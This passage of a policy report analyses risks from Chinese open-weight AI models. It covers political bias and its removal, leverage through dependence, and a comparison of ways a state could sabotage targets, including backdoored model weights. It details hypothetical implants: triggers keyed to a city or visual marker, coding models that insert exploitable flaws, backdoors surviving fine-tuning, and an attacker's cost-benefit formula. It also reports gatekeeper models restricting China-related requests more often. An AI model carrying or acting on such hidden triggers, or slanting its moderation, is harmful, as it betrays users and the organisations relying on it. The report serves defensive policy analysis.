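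These refusals have little influence. A programmer who can't get a Volt Typhoon detector from one model will ask another, and will have learned that the first refuses such requests.

### From a biased answer to a changed belief

All these tests measure what models write. Influence also requires people to read the answers, believe them and change their views as a result. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a Chinese model's ordinary answers change people's views of China. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), notes that research into how chatbots affect individuals' views has only just begun.

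The closest experiments used models that researchers had deliberately biased. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues told chatbots to argue for a candidate, in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

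These results make it plausible that a Chinese model could change some minds, but the effect would probably be smaller than in the studies. Lin's chatbots were trying to persuade people who had agreed to a political conversation. R1's stock answers read like official statements, and a foreigner who asks about Taiwan and gets a paragraph about "China's sacred territory" may trust the model less. Fisher's results are more relevant to subjects where the reader has no firm opinion and the slant is harder to spot.

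Qwen3 seems better suited to that kind of influence. When China Media Project (2026) asked it about China's international reputation, it said the world views China increasingly positively. Polling by the Pew Research Center shows that views are improving but broadly negative. The researchers then made the model begin its reasoning with a sentence about following rules for answers on China, and it listed rules such as focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. When they substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium, it listed neutrality instead. The forced sentence suggests that rules exist, so the model may have invented their wording, but the difference between countries is harder to explain that way.

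Open weights make it fairly cheap to test whether a model's political alignment changes its users' views. Researchers could randomly assign people to the original Qwen3.8-27B or to Nous Research's modified version, have them ask the same questions, and survey their views before the conversation and a month later. Further training can also change a model's style and accuracy, so the researchers would need to compare the two versions on politically neutral topics as well.

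### Who notices the bias and who removes it

The bias is easy to see when a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, a standard demonstration since R1 came out, and some people therefore doubt that it matters. Selective answers are harder to spot, because a reader who doesn't already know the missing fact won't notice that it is missing. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and more often endorse the official position. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found few outright refusals from DeepSeek but substantial rewording and omission.

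Others point out that developers can train the bias out, and the evidence for this is strong. Nous Research's further training cut the share of answers that adopted the state's account from 22 to 0.9 percent. Interpretic AI reports a fall from 86.7 to 3.5 percent, and Hirundo reports a fall from 89.8 to 2.8 percent. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the bias, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the result. But the retraining appeared to reduce accuracy. When they used GPT-4.1 to compare the retrained model's answers with those of the original R1, jailbroken so that it would answer, GPT-4.1 rated the original more accurate 58 percent of the time. Ozerov also warns that modified Qwen models can still show the original bias.

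But a remedy only works if somebody applies it. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) tests small models that decide what other AI systems may answer or do. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, used 496 pairs of requests, one about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. On a 100-point scale, a Qwen-based model from Perplexity rated the China requests 16 points more deserving of restriction. The gap was almost zero for OpenAI's equivalent and about five points for Google's. Perplexity had shown the year before that it could remove Chinese censorship, yet this product still had it. Hirundo has a commercial interest in promoting its patches, which reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent in the models where it was substantial.

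Leybovich's test also bears on the objection that political bias is irrelevant to most of a model's work. The objection seems right for Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, because few of its guests ask about Xinjiang. It is weaker when a model controls what another system may search for, because the user sees only that the request failed and may never learn that a Chinese model was involved. Ozerov found that some models also inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine work. One of them was OpenAI's latest image model, so avoiding Chinese models would not completely prevent this.

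### Leverage through dependence

Sharma argues that the models' political content and the fear of backdoors distract from a larger source of power, which is other countries' need for the next release. A government can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it will fall behind if it can't get better ones. Sharma draws this lesson from Huawei, arguing that customers' dependence on its equipment was the source of power, even though no backdoor was confirmed.

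On this account, the free model draws customers to paid products. Alibaba gives away Qwen partly to attract business to its cloud. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese makers could run its latest model on the day it was released in spring 2026. If a country's engineers, software and data centres all came to rely on Chinese models, chips and cloud services together, the model would be easier to replace than the rest.

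Sharma concedes that this has not happened yet. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can switch to an American model within months is only "a shopper". Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. Supporters of open weights even see them as a source of independence, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Malaysian officials have described Chinese open models as something they can control. But the "sovereign AI" system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

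Booz Allen draws a different lesson from Huawei and wants the United States to block Chinese models now, before removing them becomes as expensive as removing Huawei's equipment has been. Sharma thinks a ban wouldn't address the main problem, since most of the countries at stake are outside American control and adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap and adaptable. Better American open models would give those countries an alternative. Sharma's argument seems the stronger one for countries other than the United States, though it doesn't settle what an American defence contractor should use.

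Dependence on Chinese models would be more useful to China than an implant for winning concessions in peacetime, but a working implant would be better for causing sudden damage in a war. A government can openly threaten to withhold its next model and repeat the threat in later disputes, whereas threatening to trigger an implant would prompt everyone to look for it. However, withholding a model wouldn't immediately disrupt a power station, and a customer with several months' notice could switch. Using this leverage would also drive some buyers to other suppliers, as with rare earths.

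### A model can have both

Political alignment is hardly evidence of sabotage, though it doesn't rule it out. China's content rules cover every developer that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so sabotaged and clean models are both likely to show political bias.

Open political alignment and hidden sabotage both work only while foreigners trust the models enough to use them, so one might undermine the other. A government that valued its growing foreign audience would have more to lose if someone discovered an implant. But propaganda officials and intelligence officers may not coordinate, and an intelligence service planning sabotage could even prefer a model that sometimes criticises Beijing, because foreign buyers would find it more reassuring.

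Training a model to remove its political alignment does not make it safe. Nous Research made Arete-27B by fine-tuning Alibaba's weights to change how the model answers questions about subjects such as democracy, surveillance and state ideology. If those weights had contained an implant built to survive further training, Arete-27B would probably contain it too.

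## Cases that could reverse the ranking

The table rates the four methods, with "good" meaning good for the attacker. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements and assume a competent state service targeting one known organisation.

| | Public weights | Targeted intrusion | Hosted service | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Poor: everyone gets the same file, so only the trigger selects | Good: the service picks the network | Good: the provider can single out an account | Good: the service picks the shipment or the buyer |
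| Reach into guarded networks | Fair: staff may carry the file in themselves | Fair: possible, but slow without an internet link | Poor: the owner can block it | Good: every network needs equipment |
| Control after release | Poor: no recall, updates or reports | Good: lasts until defenders evict the intruder | Good: the provider can change any answer | Fair: only if the device can receive a signal |
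| Evidence left behind | Poor: permanent copies, though hard to read | Fair: the intruder can delete some of it | Good: the victim keeps only the answers | Fair: few devices, but conclusive if opened |
| Cost of exposure | Poor: suspicion spreads to the country's other models | Good: states have carried on after exposure | Fair: customers leave the service | Poor: the service loses the supplier and all similar devices |
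| Certainty of effect | Poor: depends on adoption, survival and the trigger | Good: the intruder can check the system first | Good: works while the target stays a customer | Good: the service can test the device before delivery |

Public weights rank last, with five poor ratings out of six. The evidence rating is the easiest of the five to dispute, because Matsuoka considers today's weight scanners promising but incomplete, and permanent copies don't harm the attacker if nobody can interpret them.

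A single poor rating can rule a method out, so adding up the ratings would be misleading. For example, a hosted service has four good ratings but is useless against a network that blocks it. The ranking could therefore change for targets or circumstances where some criteria matter much more than others.

### An isolated defence network

The first case is hypothetical, since no security analyst appears to have published one like it. A defence ministry runs its AI on a network with no internet connection. The ministry blocks every foreign service, but its staff import model files after a security check.

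The premise that the attacker has better alternatives is weaker when a ministry runs the model on an air-gapped network. Such a network can't reach hosted services, and an intruder has to cross the air gap. Stuxnet did so at Natanz, probably on a USB drive, but few operations have had that much effort behind them. If the implant were in the model file, the ministry would unknowingly bring it across when it installed the model.

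But the ministry would have to accept the file. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended in November 2026 that the US government bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American defence network is therefore unlikely to import Qwen under its own name, though a renamed derivative is more plausible. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". The committees also want an AI bill of materials listing what went into a system, which would help if suppliers knew this information and reported it honestly.

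The attacker would have to know which family of models the ministry was going to approve, perhaps a year in advance. It would also need a trigger that came up in the ministry's ordinary work, because nobody could send one in from outside. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical military model that turns dovish or unreliable when someone mentions a particular city. In a crisis over that city, the ministry's own staff would supply the trigger. The city would also be mentioned in every newsroom that used the model, and in the attacker's own defence ministry.

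In the earlier example, an implant in the weights had only a 20 percent chance of working even after it reached its target, because it had to survive and then encounter its trigger. Suppose a hardware implant has a 10 percent chance of working against this network. Public weights would match that only if the ministry had a 50 percent chance of adopting the model, and few services could be that confident about a foreign ministry's choice. A rational service would choose hardware or recruit an insider. It would prefer the weights only if it had very good information about the ministry's purchasing plans.

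Even then, the ministry might only let the model draft documents. Matsuoka argues that hidden compromise is hard to exclude from a whole AI system but "straightforward to constrain at carefully designed system boundaries". A ministry that has already isolated its network is likely to restrict its agents too, and the attacker would get no report in either case.

The first test of whether this case is real would be an inventory of the models running on guarded networks. If none are derived from Chinese models, there is nothing to attack. If some are, the decisive evidence would be an imported file containing an implant whose trigger made sense only on that kind of network.

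### The weeks before a war

Analysts have published military scenarios, but none depends on an open release. IFP suggests that an attacker could lure forces into a vulnerable position by making a system that combines battlefield intelligence omit information. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, then fails to engage the target.

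If the sabotage needs to work only once and a war is at stake, the premises about permanent evidence and damaging exposure no longer hold. But the weeks before a war are too late to publish a model and wait for the enemy's armed forces to adopt it. The state would have to release the sabotaged model long before then, already knowing whom it would fight and which systems would depend on it.

The attackers would also need to know that the implant would work. At a 6 percent chance per target, an implant aimed at 20 military organisations would have about a 71 percent chance of working in at least one of them, if the chances were independent. They aren't, because all 20 would have the same file, and a mistake in the trigger would make it fail everywhere. The 71 percent also does little to help a commander decide whether a particular radar station will be blind on the first night. A service that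 wanted to cause confusion and did not care where might accept those odds.

An implant that acted early could warn the enemy of the attack, or start a war while the government still hoped to settle the crisis. The enemy might also switch off every Chinese model as tension rose. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, but might need up to six months to replace one built into a larger system (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). If armed forces are similar, the implants most likely to still be running on the day of the attack are those in the systems that are hardest to replace.

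An intelligence service that expects war soon should rely on network footholds like the ones Volt Typhoon maintains, because its operators can check the day before an attack that they still work. If the service has also hidden an implant in a model's weights, it should trigger that too, since it has little reason left to save it. The approach of war is therefore a much weaker reason to have relied on an implant than to trigger one that already exists.

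Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to spend heavily on degrading each other's models yet, because AI is not yet essential to weapons development, but they expect that to change. There would be a real case for suspecting sabotage if a group of failures began when the fighting did, affected only systems built on one model, and recurred when investigators ran the recorded inputs through an archived copy of that model. The failures alone would be weak evidence of sabotage, because jamming, hacking and overload also break systems in wartime.

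### A coding model inside other firms' tools

In the best-developed published scenario, by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese operatives poison the training data of an American company's coding model, then use the flaws in the code it writes to attack banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The company finds out nine months later. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so the victims have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

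Applying this scenario to a Chinese open-weight model extends the hypothetical further, but the kinds of products it would involve already exist. Cursor, a coding platform that SpaceX bought in August 2026, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to the investor Tunguz, Composer 2 launched to more than one million daily users. Cursor's rival Cognition built SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7. Cognition acknowledged that concerns about Chinese base models "are real" and said it had trained its own model for trustworthiness.

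Other Western companies use Chinese models in their own operations. Constantin reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported spending at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models. Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM, according to Fortune (2026). Luria adds that the legal AI company Harvey built a model on Kimi and that Thomson Reuters has an in-house model descended from Qwen. Price explains much of this use. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

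Coding tools are different because their output leaves the company. Luria observes that running the model on one's own servers doesn't help when the weakness is in the code it writes. A ministry that bans Chinese models may still buy software from a firm whose programmers use Cursor, and inspecting the ministry's own systems would not turn up a model. The premise about aiming fails here because the target no longer has to download the model, so wide distribution becomes useful to the attacker.

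Customers may not know which base model they are using, either. Composer 2's Chinese origin became public only after an outside developer identified it. Cognition disclosed only that it had built SWE-1.5, an earlier model, from a "leading open-source base model", which may not have been Chinese.

An implant would first have to survive the product maker's own training. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest went into further training on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning, the two phases that Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The share of computing power spent on later training is a poor guide to whether an implant would survive, however. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding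 and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that hidden behaviour in a small Qwen coding model could survive both kinds of training.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that further training can even strengthen an implant. In their experiments, the hidden behaviour helped the model earn reward. Training would not strengthen a habit of writing insecure code in this way unless the habit also made tasks easier to finish.

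The harder problem is finding the flaws afterwards. Suppose one million users each accept 20 pieces of code a day, and the implant adds an exploitable flaw to one piece in a million. That makes 20 flaws a day. If reviewers catch 80 percent of them, about 1,460 a year remain. If one in a thousand of those ends up in software the service cares about, it gains one or two useful openings a year. All these figures except the number of users are invented. To find the openings, the service would need to know in advance what kind of flaw to look for and how to recognise it from outside.

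An attacker would only need to predict that some popular tool would choose a model it had sabotaged, not that Cursor in particular would choose Kimi. After the launch, Moonshot said in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". A developer may therefore learn who its largest customers are. This would help an attacker, but the attacker could not use it to change the weights those customers already have.

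The tool's maker can still move to another model. Cursor told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", and it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. In the published scenario, Chinese companies gain market share after the American developer's failure. If the sabotaged model were Chinese, discovery of the sabotage would instead give customers a strong reason to leave Chinese companies, and Chinese programmers who had used the model would also have to replace flawed code.

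An intelligence service acting rationally would still choose intrusion to target one particular software maker, because intrusion gives it control over a chosen product, as in the SolarWinds operation. If the service wants many openings and can search for them with little effort, sabotaging public weights becomes a serious alternative. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to reversing the ranking. Even then, the service might not need sabotage, because it may be able to hijack some coding agents through weaknesses that nobody planted. According to CNAS, US government tests found that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

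An unusual flaw would be convincing evidence of sabotage if it appeared in unrelated companies' programs that were all written with descendants of one base model, but not in code written with other models. Proof that intruders had used the flaw before anyone published it would make an accident hard to believe.

### A laboratory without skilled intruders

The fourth case does not apply to China, which has many skilled hackers. It might apply to a smaller state with a successful AI company and a weak intelligence service, or to a faction inside a company that cannot ask its government's hackers for help. Breaking in would be a poor option for either, so the premise about alternatives again appears to fail.

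Two published scenarios resemble this one. Banerjee and Aarne worry that executives at a leading AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, partly because senior people can often override security controls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to hack into a state's military robots and seize control of them. Neither scenario involves publishing weights, which this report adds as a hypothetical.

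Forethought's scenario also points to a weakness in the case, because a group that controls a leading laboratory but lacks intruders may soon be able to use AI instead. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report says that an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself. The model was about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In the following weeks, someone breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly with an AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Fedasiuk notes that Google had already found malware that used Qwen models to write code during an intrusion.

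Still, building an exploit is only part of an intrusion. Keeping access for years without being noticed takes patience and organisation, and the South Korean breaches give little evidence of whether AI can supply those. A group that needed access for a crisis years away might have to wait for better models, but it could train an implant into a model's weights now.

But a group that controls a laboratory usually controls its hosted service too, and using the service requires no hackers, so it would be the rational first choice. The group would have reason to sabotage public weights only if it knew of targets that refuse to use the service but will run the model themselves.

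The greatest danger to the faction comes from the company's other researchers, who may notice the extra training examples. If they report the work, the faction also loses the laboratory. Training records or staff testimony would be the best evidence that this case had occurred, especially if the sponsor had no record of successful intrusions against similar targets. An implant alone would not show why somebody had chosen that method.

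### Adding a cheap, unlikely option

A service can use several methods, and it might add an implant to better operations because the implant requires few resources and could work when the others fail. A last-place ranking in the table therefore does not show that a state would leave public weights alone.

Let p be the chance that the implant works, q the chance that the other operations succeed anyway, and B the benefit of success. The implant costs c. It has a chance e of exposure, which would do L units of harm to the state's other options. Assuming that the chances are independent and that succeeding twice brings no extra benefit, the implant is worth adding if:

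p(1 − q)B > c + eL

In an example with invented numbers, p is 6 percent, q is 60 percent, B is 100 units, c is 0.5 and e is 10 percent. The left-hand side is then 2.4, so the implant is worth adding if L is less than 19. With these numbers, the decision depends mainly on how much the other options would suffer.

A scandal would harm existing intrusions least, since they don't rely on the victim's trust, though it might prompt victims to search their networks and find the intruders. Chinese hardware would face more suspicion. Hosted services would lose customers and the data those customers submit, and political influence would lose part of its audience.

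Exposure could do the most damage to the leverage that comes from dependence, which Beijing appears to value. The State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which in turn attracts more users. If these benefits were worth 200 units to Beijing and exposure destroyed a fifth of them, L would be at least 40, and adding the implant would make the whole set of options worse.

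The portfolio objection is therefore strong in general but weaker for China in peacetime, because so much else for China depends on foreigners trusting its models. It becomes stronger as war approaches and the benefits of that trust shrink. It would also be stronger for a state with no AI industry to protect, but such a state has no popular model to put an implant in.

That state could instead try to sabotage somebody else's model, as the operatives do in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, and let suspicion fall on the developer. It would avoid much of the damage from exposure but would be less certain that the sabotage would work. Attackers who poison public data cannot control whether a developer's filters remove the poisoned data or whether the model learns the intended behaviour, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".
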